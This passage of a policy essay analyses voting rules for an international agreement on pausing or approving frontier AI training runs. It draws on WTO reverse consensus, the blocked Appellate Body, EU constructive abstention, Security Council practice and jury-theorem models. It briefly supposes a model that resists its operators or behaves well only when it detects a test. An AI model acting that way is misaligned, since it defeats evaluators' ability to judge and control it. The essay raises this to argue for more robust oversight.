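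Still, a default that no vote can stop may fail if states dispute who was entitled to trigger it. Iran, Russia and China deny that the snapback notice was valid and treat the sanctions as void. When the United States tried to use the mechanism in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, most Council members replied that it no longer had the right. The Council took no action, and other governments acted as if the sanctions had not returned. Russia and China could also obstruct enforcement in the committee needed to oversee the sanctions, because such committees work by consensus.

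### The same five governments under opposite findings

A reversed rule for scale-up can favor caution, by letting a finding of "not yet adequate" stand unless all states overturn it, or speed, by letting a finding of "adequate" stand unless enough states object. In the opening example, A, C and D want the run in State A to go ahead, B opposes it and E abstains. The table keeps those positions fixed and changes only the finding and the rule.

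| Technical body's finding | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet adequate | Stands unless all five overturn it | No run, because B will not overturn it |
| Adequate | Stands unless all five overturn it | The run goes ahead |
| Adequate | Stands unless two states object | The run goes ahead, because only B objects |
| Adequate | Stands unless one state objects | No run |

Three of the five governments favour the run in every row. In the top two rows, which use full reverse consensus, the experts' finding determines the result regardless of these votes. In practice some governments would change their minds after reading the report, but the finding would still determine the result unless all five opposed it.

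Suppose the technical body and the five states each have a 20% chance of misjudging a run, independently of one another.

| Rule | Chance of approving an unsafe run | Chance of refusing a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| Either finding stands unless all five states overturn it | 13% | 13% |
| "Not yet adequate" stands unless all five overturn it; "adequate" stands unless three object | 1.2% | 18% |
| "Not yet adequate" stands unless all five overturn it; "adequate" stands unless two object | 0.16% | 34% |

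Full reverse consensus does badly here. A simple majority of the same states, with no technical body, would make each error only 5.8% of the time, because it pools five judgements while reverse consensus relies mainly on one. Reverse consensus would do better than the majority only if the experts were wrong less than about 9% of the time. They might well be that accurate, since they would see the code and the test results, and the governments' errors would not be fully independent. But the case for full reverse consensus still depends on an unusually reliable technical body.

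The mixed rules in the lower rows look more attractive for a decision that could be irreversible. They make a refusal nearly impossible to overturn, while an approval has to pass a second check. With a threshold of two objections, B could not stop an approved run alone, but it would need to convince only one other government. A would probably dislike these rules, because B alone could keep any refusal by the technical body in place for as long as it liked.

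WTO members could accept automatic rulings partly because most expected to bring complaints as well as face them. That reciprocity would be weaker for AI, because the states with frontier laboratories would make nearly all the applications. Those states would know in advance which findings would cost them money, so they would care a lot about who wrote them.

### How one member emptied the Appellate Body

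The WTO's reversed rule did not cover appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panel reports. The Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. Members serve for four years and can be reappointed once. The Dispute Settlement Body appoints them by ordinary consensus, so any government can block an appointment.

The WTO's drafters had some reason not to worry about members blocking consensus. According to Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, members were expected to do so only over a vital national interest, as in the GATT period.

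The United States began using the gap under President Obama. In 2011 it declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, an American, and in 2016 it blocked one for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, who had sat on several cases that went against the United States. Under President Trump it blocked every appointment. By December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear a case, and that member's term ended on 30 November 2020, according to International Arbitration (2025), a law firm's website.

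The American complaint has some substance. The USTR, the US government's trade office, argued in a 2020 report that the Appellate Body chronically broke its own rules. For example, it had to finish each appeal within 90 days, but after 2011 it repeatedly took longer. The United States also accuses the body of inventing obligations that members never accepted, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

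Under the GATT, a government that thought a ruling had gone too far could block its adoption. Reverse consensus removed that option by making adoption automatic. This probably made the fight over appointments more likely, because blocking them was one of the few ways a member acting alone could still put pressure on the judges.

Losing governments also regained their old veto once the Appellate Body was empty. Under Article 16 of the WTO's dispute rules, members cannot consider a panel's report for adoption while an appeal is pending. The reversed vote on reports is still in the text, but a government that loses before a panel can prevent it by filing an appeal that no one can hear. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Many of these appeals have come from the United States, according to International Arbitration.

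At the meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members, about four fifths of the WTO, to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The group made this proposal for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again. Members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final, which would close the gap by abolishing appeals. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years.

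Their paper concerns the substitute that other governments built in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). The MPIA relies on a separate article of the WTO's dispute rules that lets two governments send a dispute to arbitration if both agree. Participants promise to use such arbitration for appeals among themselves. According to Sidley (2020), written when the arrangement began, each participant may nominate one candidate, senior WTO officials screen the nominees, and the participants appoint a pool of ten. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from the pool, hear each appeal.

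Cambodia joined the MPIA in September 2026, bringing it to 62 members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China, Japan, Britain and the European Union take part. The United States is not listed as a participant in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026), and any dispute with it can still end in an appeal to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body, which leaves the ruling unadopted.

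This partial repair worked because trade disputes usually involve two governments, which can settle them without a third if both are willing. With a pause on frontier AI, however, if the United States or China blocked appointments to the technical body, the remaining states could set up their own panel of experts, but its findings would not bind the country most likely to be training the next model.

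### Who appoints the technical body

If findings stand unless states vote to overturn them, the veto moves to whatever decisions still need agreement. At the WTO, that was the choice of judges. In the EU, it was partly the earlier vote on whether a country had failed to act. An AI agreement would have several such decisions, including the choice of experts, their budget and the standard they apply.

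The International Seabed Authority fills its Legal and Technical Commission without giving each state a veto. Governments nominate candidates, and the Council elects them for five years, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. The treaty provides for 15 members, but the Council may add more. The Authority's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes first part of 31st session* (2026) reports 41 members, 33 of whom took part, so the pressure for seats seems to have been strong.

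When the Commission cannot reach consensus, it decides by a majority of the members voting. If 33 vote, 17 people could recommend a mine that 34 governments would be unable to stop, so states understandably want their own nationals among the 17. States would compete even harder for seats on a similar AI technical body, and those seats might go to experts whom governments trusted to be loyal.

An agreement must also specify what happens if the technical body issues no finding, perhaps because it has no members. If a run may not begin without a finding of "adequate", a state that wants to prolong the pause can block appointments to the body. If a run may begin unless the body finds against it, a state that wants to scale up has the same reason to block them. Forbidding runs without a finding is safer, but it gives a cautious government an indirect veto over all scale-up.

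Drafters could make this tactic much harder. Experts could stay in office until their successors arrive, so that blocking an appointment would leave the old member in place. A single long term would remove the threat that the United States used against Chang, though it would make a poor choice harder to correct. Nominees could take their seats unless two thirds of the states rejected them, which would extend the reversed rule to appointments. Or the agreement could follow the MPIA and draw the experts for each case at random from a larger pool, so that no government could choose who judged its rival's run.

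These rules would have to be in the treaty from the start, and the major powers would have to sign it. A government that gives up its veto over findings will want something in return, most obviously a veto over who makes them. If negotiators grant that, they will probably recreate the weakness that let one government empty the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments. A two-thirds vote on appointments, with members serving until replaced, would be harder for the major powers to accept, but it would prevent one government from doing this.

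## The case for softening unanimity

Majority voting and reverse consensus both require the major powers to give up a veto. States can instead keep unanimity but soften it by letting a government that dislikes a proposal abstain, which neither endorses nor blocks it.

Under strict unanimity, a government has to support a proposal or block it. Many governments object to taking part but don't much mind if others go ahead. If they can step aside, the others can act, and nobody has to carry out a decision it opposed. States may then join stronger agreements and let more decisions through, because no majority can bind them. Small states have particular reason to want that protection. Germany has long wanted to abolish unanimity in EU foreign policy, which annoys small countries that see the veto as a potential lifeline, according to Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner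 les vetos nationaux*. In 2026 Germany campaigned for a milder change, under which governments would abstain from initiatives they now block.

### Constructive abstention in the European Union

The EU's 27 governments make most foreign policy decisions by unanimity, but an ordinary abstention does not block a decision, so the rule works more like consensus. The decision still binds the government that abstained. Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union also allows constructive abstention, in which a government abstains and makes a formal declaration. It then need not apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU and must refrain from any action "likely to conflict with or impede" EU action under it. The other governments must respect its position. *Simple abstention and constructive abstention in context of international economic sanctions* explains that without this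 option, an unwilling state might have to vote against the decision.

A decision fails if at least one third of the states make the declaration and those states have at least one third of the population. Duval (2026), in *The European treaties offer untapped opportunities to overcome deadlocks*, reads this as requiring approval by two thirds of the states with two thirds of the population. The treaty is looser than that, because the abstainers must meet both thresholds to stop a decision. The eight most populous members, with about three quarters of the EU's population, could all opt out without stopping a decision, because eight is one short of a third of 27.

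In February 2008, Cyprus became the first state to use constructive abstention on an EU security mission (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023). The EU was about to send police and judges to Kosovo, which was preparing to declare independence from Serbia. Cyprus feared that this would encourage the breakaway north of its own island, but once it looked isolated, it abstained instead of vetoing the mission. Its abstention made little difference to staffing. Spain, which was just as opposed to Kosovo's independence, voted for the mission but contributed nothing, while Cyprus sent one police officer in 2016.

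Most later cases concern Ukraine. Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained on supplying lethal weapons and supported only non-lethal aid. Hungary abstained on a military assistance mission in October 2022. It also abstained on a plan to supply ammunition, but promised not to block other countries (the Hungarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Hungary will not participate in the arms transfers to Ukraine*).

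The money for this aid comes from the European Peace Facility, a fund that member states finance outside the EU budget. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/509* (2021), as since amended, a state that constructively abstains from lethal aid pays nothing towards it but must pay extra towards other measures. The amount of lethal aid stays the same, and the state saves no money by abstaining. According to Daily News Hungary's *No veto*, when the EU added 5 billion euros to the fund in 2024, Hungary still owed a share of 50 million but could decide what it was used for, an exemption its foreign minister called "the price" of not blocking the increase.

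A state that abstains can lose its say in later decisions. In May 2024 Hungary constructively abstained from a decision on how to distribute profits from frozen Russian assets. A month later, the committee of the fund handling those profits gave the first instalment to Ukraine's armed forces without letting Hungary vote, because it had abstained in May. Telex's *EU approves new military aid to Ukraine without Hungary's consent* (2024) reported that Hungary's foreign minister complained of "breaking European rules". Hungary sued, but the *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24* (2026) dismissed the case in September 2026 because EU courts have no jurisdiction over political or strategic choices in foreign policy. The court did not rule on whether the committee had been entitled to exclude Hungary.

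Eleven governments, including Germany's and France's, asked that same month for greater use of constructive abstention, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* objected that constructive abstention is no substitute for a government's right to refuse. That seems correct, because abstention helps when a dissenting government can accept what the others do, but one that wants to stop them will still vote no.

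### Abstention in the Security Council

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires Security Council decisions, except those on procedure, to have nine votes in favour, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this means all five must vote in favour. In practice, the Council has long treated a resolution as adopted even if a permanent member abstains.

South Africa challenged this practice after the Council asked the International Court of Justice about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The Court's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971) rejected this argument because the Council's presidents and members had long and consistently accepted that a permanent member's voluntary abstention does not block a resolution. They had continued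 to accept this after Article 27 was amended in 1965.

A state that abstains in the Security Council can allow a decision without endorsing it, though the decision still binds it. Russia and China did this in March 2011, when the Council authorised the use of force in Libya. That could be useful between rivals. China might tolerate an American training run that it could not be seen to approve, for instance because its own experts were divided.

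An AI agreement should specify from the start whether an abstention blocks a proposal. MIRI's summary of its two-power draft leaves this unclear. The Court took a quarter of a century after the UN's founding to confirm how the Security Council's rule on abstentions worked, and two powers disputing a training run might need an answer sooner.

### What abstention does to a vote on safety

Constructive abstention allows an EU government that does not want to arm Ukraine to keep its weapons at home. It would be less useful to a state that objects to a training run, because abstaining would excuse the state from taking part but leave it exposed to the model's risks, which concern it more.

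If State B constructively abstained from State A's run on the EU's terms, the duty not to impede the others would make its position worse, because it would have to give up the sanctions and sabotage that MIRI's draft allows against dangerous work. If the agreement also copied the European Peace Facility's voting rule, B might lose its vote on the run's safety conditions or on whether to pause the run. That rule is reasonable when only the contributors' money is at stake, but states that abstain from a training run should keep a full vote on anything that affects safety.

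Abstentions also weaken unanimity as a safeguard against false approvals. Suppose again that each of five states has an independent 20% chance of misjudging a run, and that the run goes ahead if no state objects. A state that thinks the run is unsafe sometimes abstains to avoid a quarrel.

| How often a state with doubts abstains | Chance of approving an unsafe run | Chance of refusing a safe run |
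|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.03% | 67% |
| One time in four | 1.0% | 56% |
| Half the time | 7.8% | 41% |

A simple majority of the same five states, all voting honestly, would make each error 5.8% of the time. So if states with doubts abstain half the time, softened unanimity makes both errors more often than majority voting. Abstentions would do less damage if governments abstained only when their doubts were mild, but governments often abstain to avoid offending a powerful state. That pressure would probably be greatest when a major power badly wanted its run approved.

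Copying the EU's one-third limit would help somewhat. In the opening example, B and E are two of the five states and have 45% of the population, so A's run would fail if both made the formal declaration. If E abstained without a declaration, the limit would not apply and the run could go ahead.

Constructive abstention works better for decisions whose effects a state can avoid. Suppose the members want to build a shared data centre for testing models. E could decline to fund or host it, and the others could build it elsewhere. To discourage free riding, the agreement could require E to pay more towards something else, such as inspectors' salaries, much as the European Peace Facility does.

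### When silence counts as consent

Under a silence procedure, the chair sends every member a text, which passes unless someone objects by a deadline. The EU's governments started one on 13 February 2008 to formalise the Kosovo mission, and deployment began three days later. The UN General Assembly adopted a similar procedure in March 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting, and gave them at least 72 hours to object.

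If only objections count, any member can still stop a text alone, whereas under reverse consensus a single supporter can save it. But a member has to object to stop the text, not just withhold its signature. Many governments that would hesitate to sign a text will not bother to oppose it, or will not want others to know that they did. Suppose each member of a fifteen-state council independently would sign a given proposal 90% of the time, object 3% of the time and otherwise keep quiet. The proposal would pass 21% of the time if every member had to sign, and 63% of the time if only objections counted.

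Counting silence as consent is a dangerous rule for approving a scale-up. A government with few AI experts might not finish reading a long technical report before the deadline, and its silence would then count as consent to the run. Permission to train should require a recorded vote.

Silence procedures suit restrictions much better. Under MIRI's draft, either power can end an emergency cut to the compute limits by doing nothing for thirty days. A silence procedure would instead require a power that wanted to end the cut to object within that time, and the other power would know it had objected.

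The agreement could also require objectors to give reasons. The EU has such a rule for the few foreign policy decisions that its governments take by qualified majority. One government can prevent the vote, but only by declaring "vital and stated reasons of national policy". The EU's foreign policy chief then looks for a solution that the government can accept. In an AI agreement, the technical body could answer the stated reasons in writing, which would at least expose weak objections.

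### Judging a state without its consent

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a forum that included both Cold War blocs and became the OSCE in 1995, decided by consensus, so any state could block criticism of itself. In January 1992, its foreign ministers agreed in Prague on an exception, now known as consensus minus one, for "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of CSCE commitments. The CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992) allowed the other states to act in such cases without the consent of the state concerned, but only through political declarations or other political steps that applied outside its territory.

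They first used the exception that May, over the war in Bosnia. CVCE (2005), a research archive on European integration, records that the CSCE's senior officials decided that, until 30 June, they would act on the crisis without Yugoslavia's consent. In a statement circulated by the United Nations, the Yugoslav diplomat Djoric (1992) passed on the government's view that the decision was a compromise after "long and arduous negotiations", and its complaint that it could neither accept the text nor prevent its adoption.

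On 8 July the other states went further and suspended Yugoslavia, again by consensus minus one, according to CVCE. They planned to review the suspension by 13 October, but Yugoslavia did not return until November 2000, according to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*.

The suspension did not end the war, which continued until 1995. In 1993 Yugoslavia also refused to let CSCE monitors stay in Kosovo and two other regions while it remained suspended. An AI agreement that suspended a violator might lose its inspectors in the same way, when it most needed them. Removing the state's vote on its own case would be safer than suspending its membership.

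The OSCE describes the action against Yugoslavia as the only use of consensus minus one. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, using the rule against Russia would have required every other participating state to agree, including Belarus. Belarus had let Russian troops attack from its territory, so it was very unlikely to do so. Some governments probably also wanted to keep one of the few forums where they still met Russian officials.

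Any two allied violators can protect each other. If A and D have both secretly trained models above the cap, D can object when the others judge A, and A can object when they judge D. The others could judge A and D together and exclude both from the vote, but then someone has to decide which states belong in the case. If accusers could decide, B could accuse A, C and D at once and would need only E's agreement to convict all three.

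Experience with the UN Charter suggests that members should not decide which of them must abstain. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes about it. South Africa relied on this rule in the Namibia case, but the International Court of Justice replied that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists, and the Council had listed Namibia as a "situation". In an AI agreement, the technical body could instead name the states that its evidence implicates, and those states would automatically lose their votes on the case.

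The Council in MIRI's draft has only two members, so consensus minus one would leave the accuser as the only judge. The United States or China could find the other in breach on its own vote, and other governments would learn nothing from the finding that they had not already learned from the accusation.

Consensus minus one makes sense for judging a breach, where the accused state has an obvious reason to vote for itself, but not for approving a training run. One state may object to another's run because it honestly reads the evidence differently, and excluding the objector would abolish its veto.

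Even for breaches, requiring all the remaining states to agree is probably too demanding. Seven of the eight IAEA resolutions on Iran described earlier drew at least two votes against, so consensus minus one would have blocked them. An AI agreement could instead require agreement from two thirds of the states that the evidence does not implicate. In the example, after A and D lost their votes, any two of B, C and E could find them in breach.

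## Do votes on safety find the truth or settle interests?

All the error rates so far depend on the assumption that governments vote honestly on whether a training run is safe. If they do, one can judge a voting rule by how often it leads to a false approval or a false refusal. If governments instead vote for whatever suits them, the vote count contains little information about safety, and one can judge the rule only by whether it is fair and whether the losers will respect the result.

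A vote on scale-up involves partly a question of fact, such as whether a particular model would resist its operators, and partly a question that no test result could settle, such as how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that arguments about groups finding the truth apply only to decisions that can be factually correct or incorrect, so they apply only to the first part of the vote.

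An agreement could separate the question of how much risk is acceptable from the question of how risky a given training run is. States would negotiate a risk limit first, and later vote only on whether a run falls below it. They would still argue, but a government that objected to a run would have to say whether it disputed the evidence or the limit.

### The jury theorem and the best threshold

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting a vote on a factual question. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters err independently. A majority is then more reliable than any one voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The wrong side may come up more often than the right one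 in a few tosses, but it almost never will in a great many.

Suppose each state has its own evidence about a run, and this evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. (The earlier examples used 80%, which is probably too high when no one has a settled test of safety.) A majority of five states is then right 84% of the time, and a majority of fifteen 95%.

A simple majority is the best rule only if approving an unsafe run and refusing a safe one are about equally harmful. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best rule for voters of differing ability, and Ruth Ben-Yashar and Nitzan extended the result to errors that do unequal harm. If five states vote on their evidence, and each state's evidence favours approval for 70% of safe runs and 30% of unsafe ones, each yes vote multiplies the odds that the run is safe by 7/3 and each no vote divides them by 7/3. If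 the odds start even, four yes votes and one no vote raise them to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. Approval is worthwhile if these odds exceed *L*/*C*, the harm of a false approval relative to that of a false refusal.

| Votes needed | Unsafe runs approved | Safe runs approved | Best rule if a false approval costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.4 to 2.3 times as much as a false refusal |
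| Four of five | 3.1% | 52.8% | 2.3 to 12.7 times as much |
| All five | 0.24% | 16.8% | 12.7 to 69 times as much |

If approving an unsafe run is more than 69 times as harmful as blocking a safe one, even five yes votes do not justify the run. The opening example's ratio of 99 allows at most a 1% chance that a run is unsafe, and after five yes votes that chance is still 1.4%.

The ranges also depend on how safe the states thought a run was before they saw any evidence. If they thought it 90% likely to be safe, every figure in the last column would be nine times as high, and unanimity would be the best rule for ratios between about 114 and 622.

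In a larger group, the risk of a very harmful error calls for a large majority but not necessarily for unanimity. If fifteen states vote, a run is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a false approval does 1,000 times as much harm as a false refusal, the best rule is to require twelve votes. It would approve 30% of safe runs and fewer than one in 10,000 unsafe runs. Unanimity would approve less than 0.5% of safe runs, and the extra protection would not justify that loss.

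If some states judge better than others, the better judges' votes should count for more. Nitzan and Paroush showed that a voter who is right with probability *r* should have a weight proportional to the logarithm of *r*/(1 − *r*). A state that is right 90% of the time would get 2.6 times the weight of one that is right 70% of the time. This supports weighted votes in principle, but only if the best-informed governments vote according to their evidence.

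### When every state reads the same report

Most states would rely on the technical body's report, so their judgements would not be independent. Secret ballots would stop voters from influencing each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that votes remain correlated if the voters share evidence, methods or assumptions.

Suppose the report has a 25% chance of pointing the wrong way, and each state has a separate 10% chance of misreading it. Each state is still right 70% of the time, as before.

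| Votes needed | Unsafe runs approved: separate evidence | Unsafe runs approved: one shared report | Safe runs approved: separate evidence | Safe runs approved: one shared report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16.3% | 25.4% | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 23.0% | 52.8% | 68.9% |
| All five | 0.24% | 14.8% | 16.8% | 44.3% |

When states rely on the same report, unanimity approves about sixty times as many unsafe runs as when each state has its own evidence. Five yes votes raise the odds that a run is safe to only 3 to 1, compared with 69 to 1 if their evidence were separate. Adding members would not help much. With a hundred states, a majority would still approve about a quarter of unsafe runs, because the report is wrong that often.

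A second evaluation would help far more than extra votes. If two technical teams each had an independent 25% chance of being misled, and a run needed a favourable report from both, they would wrongly clear an unsafe run only about 6% of the time. Under the MIRI draft, both American and Chinese inspectors would examine each run, which goes some way towards this. But the teams would also have to use different methods, because two teams using similar tests could both clear a model that behaved well only when it detected a test.

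Condorcet's other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, may also fail. Governments may usually be right overall and still usually be wrong about the few models whose test results are misleading. Those are the models for which an agreement would most need the vote to reach the right answer.

### Why an honest state might vote against its own evidence

Even a government that wants only the right answer may have a reason not to vote according to its own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that when jurors vote this way, requiring unanimity can become a weaker protection against false convictions. The same reasoning applies to a vote on a training run.

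Suppose five states must approve a run unanimously, and State B's evidence suggests the run is unsafe. B's vote affects the result only if the other four all vote yes, because any other no vote would block the run anyway. If the others vote yes only when their own evidence suggests the run is safe, then whenever B's vote matters, four states have favourable evidence and only B has unfavourable evidence. The run is then probably safe, and B should vote yes if it considers blocking a safe run as bad as approving an unsafe one.

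The other states can reason in the same way, so a yes vote no longer proves that a state has favourable evidence, and B can rely less on the others' votes. Voting settles into a stable pattern when a state with unfavourable evidence does equally well voting yes or no. With five states, evidence that is right 70% of the time, and wrongful approval and wrongful blocking treated as equally bad, this happens when such a state votes yes 58% of the time.

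| Rule and behaviour | Unsafe runs approved | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, each state votes according to its own evidence | 0.24% | 83.2% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Simple majority | 16.3% | 16.3% |

When states vote strategically, unanimity is worse than a simple majority on both counts. It also becomes less safe as the group grows. In the same model, unanimity approves 14% of unsafe runs with three states, 18% with five and 20% with nine. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise found that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may rise as the jury grows.

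The result depends heavily on the assumption that both errors are equally bad. If a false approval is ten times as bad as a false refusal, strategic voting under unanimity lets through only 0.35% of unsafe runs. Above a ratio of 12.7, B should vote no even if it knows that the other four have favourable evidence, so the paradox disappears for a group of five. Unanimity also becomes the best of the three thresholds above this ratio.

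The bigger the group, the worse a false approval must be, relative to a false rejection, before a lone doubter should vote no. With fifteen states, the doubter would have to weigh its evidence against fourteen favourable results, and should vote yes unless a false approval is about 61,000 times as bad as a false rejection. Some governments might put the ratio even higher, since a false approval could be a permanent catastrophe, but many others would doubt themselves and vote yes.

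### If states can talk before they vote

Jurors and diplomats usually talk before they vote. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* changes the model in two ways. In one version, the jury needs unanimity to acquit as well as to convict, and a split jury leads to a new trial, which is assumed to have no downside. Unanimity then does no harm. In the other, jurors take a non-binding straw poll before the real vote. Unanimity does no harm there either if jurors have very similar standards of proof, because they can report their evidence honestly in the poll and then all vote for whatever the combined evidence supports.

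In 2007, Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv showed that once voters can talk, every rule that requires more than one vote but fewer than all of them allows the same set of outcomes. This is because everyone can vote the same way after a discussion, and then no single vote changes the result. Unanimity is an exception, because one voter can always block the proposal.

Honest discussion becomes harder when governments want different things. Suppose two cautious states will approve a run only if all three states report favourable tests, while a third, keener state needs only two favourable reports. The keen state's report matters only if both of the others are favourable. In that case the keen state wants the run to go ahead whatever its own results, so it reports favourable tests even when they were unfavourable. The cautious states know this and ignore its report.

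David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen showed in 2006 that vetoes make the problem worse when states are unsure of one another's preferences. A state with a veto can block a run without persuading anybody, so its reports can change the result only by helping to get a run approved. They will therefore tend to be too favourable. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than some people had thought.

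However, *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, offers a good argument for requiring broader agreement. It models a committee that can keep gathering information until enough members agree. In the model, rules closer to unanimity led to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while majority rule was more vulnerable to impatient members. This seems relevant to AI, because a government with a laboratory waiting to start would be very impatient, and under majority rule it would need to hurry only half of the others. The benefit depends on the committee having more to learn, so it would not extend to a deadlock over how to interpret finished tests, which would produce no new evidence.

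### What people did in jury experiments

Researchers have tested these models on volunteers, usually with jars of coloured balls. The experimenters pick one of two jars, one standing for guilt and the other for innocence. Each group member privately sees one ball drawn from it, and the group votes on which jar it is. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested groups of three and six under majority rule and unanimity, with and without prior discussion. If each ball points to the right jar 70% of the time, the theory predicts that under unanimity 31% of people in groups of three, and 65% in groups of six, will vote to "convict" when their own ball suggests innocence.

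A large fraction of the volunteers did vote to convict against their own evidence. But the groups made fewer false convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory's most striking prediction. People seem to vote strategically, but not enough for unanimity to cause the extra false convictions that Feddersen and Pesendorfer feared.

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups whose members had either common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different decisions. When members could send each other messages, most of the difference disappeared and decisions improved under every rule. Members mostly revealed their evidence truthfully, even when, in theory, they had reasons not to.

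This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from laboratory volunteers, not governments. In a later experiment, committee members knew that others had different preferences, and they could send one message before voting. Le Quement and Marcin, in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, found that the vast majority of naive participants consistently told the truth, while sophisticated ones consistently lied. Governments employ professionals to decide what to disclose, so they will probably behave more like the sophisticated participants.

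### Separating a no vote from a veto

*Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) analyses a rule that lets each member consent, dissent or veto. A proposal passes if enough members consent and nobody vetoes it. Every member can block a proposal, but can also put bad news about it on record by dissenting instead of vetoing.

They illustrate this with three members whose evidence is 67% reliable and who consider both errors equally bad. Under unanimity, strategic members with unfavourable evidence sometimes consent and sometimes block, and the group gets the answer right 65% of the time. If members can dissent without vetoing, they can vote according to their evidence, and two votes out of three are enough to pass the proposal. The group is then right 74% of the time, the best that three such pieces of evidence allow.

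The argument also holds when some members are self-interested. A member that always prefers the status quo will veto under either rule, so the proposal fails. The two rules can produce different results only when no such member is present, and then the three-option rule is at least as good. A state could therefore prefer the three-option rule without knowing whether the others are honest.

A rule that lets states dissent without vetoing has its largest advantage over plain unanimity when one unfavourable result should not be enough to stop a run. In the earlier example of fifteen states, where a false approval is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, strategic voting under plain unanimity would approve only 1.6% of safe runs. If the agreement required twelve consents and no vetoes, honest states could approve 30% of them, because up to three states could dissent without blocking a run. If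 one unfavourable result should be enough to stop a run, any state that has one will veto, and the two rules work the same way.

*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016), a companion experiment, tested this on 864 people in groups of nine over fifty rounds. In one setting, every ball was 70% reliable. In the other, a single unfavourable ball was strong enough evidence that the group should keep the status quo. The table shows how often groups were wrong in the second half of the rounds.

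| Rule | All balls 70% reliable | One unfavourable ball decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Plain unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a separate veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| The same rule with different labels | 36.3% | 15.7% |

Majority rule and unanimity each did badly in one of the settings, while majority rule with a separate veto did fairly well in both. The gap between 13.3% and 10.0% was not statistically significant. A rule that does fairly well in both settings is useful for an agreement that would cover many different runs and could not renegotiate its voting rule for each. Almost all the mistakes under unanimity in the first setting were false refusals. People with an unfavourable ball blocked 47% of the time, about twice the rate predicted by the theory.

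The last row shows how much ballot wording can matter. The experimenters kept the rule but renamed the three options, so that "red" blocked the decision and "abstain" only counted against it. People who had seen a red ball blocked 28% of the time, compared with 2% under the original labels, and the rule lost nearly all its advantage over unanimity. Bouton and colleagues doubt that experienced diplomats would make this mistake. Even so, an AI agreement could easily label one option "against" and another "veto" instead of using "no" for both.

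Abstention in the Security Council already works roughly this way. Bouton and colleagues cite a count in which 300 of the 1,068 resolutions adopted between 1946 and 1997 passed without all five permanent members voting in favour. In December 1973 all five abstained on a resolution that passed on the votes of the elected members. These cases show that governments will use a middle option, though perhaps to avoid offence rather than to report honest doubts.

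Discussion cannot always replace the option to dissent, because governments keep secrets. In March 1994, before the genocide in Rwanda, several governments and officials knew about the training of militias, hidden weapons and the registration of Tutsis in the capital. Bouton and colleagues note that nobody shared this intelligence with the Security Council when it took its key decisions. A government whose spies had learned something alarming about a rival's model might be equally reluctant to explain itself, but it could still dissent.

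For an asymmetric veto, this suggests requiring a minimum number of consents as well as the absence of a veto. The argument assumes that self-interested members prefer the status quo, but with frontier AI some will want the run to go ahead because they expect to own or use the model. Their automatic consents would help to reach the required number, so an honest state could no longer trust that withholding its consent would affect the outcome, and would have to veto instead. Counting consents only from states with no stake in the model would reduce the problem, although most governments would have some stake.

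### The lone actor and the lone objector

If five states each have evidence that is right 70% of the time, and any one of them can start a run alone, an unsafe run would go ahead 83% of the time. This is the unilateralist's curse that Bostrom and colleagues described. If every state has a veto instead, the group would refuse a safe run 83% of the time. In both cases, adding more states makes the error more likely.

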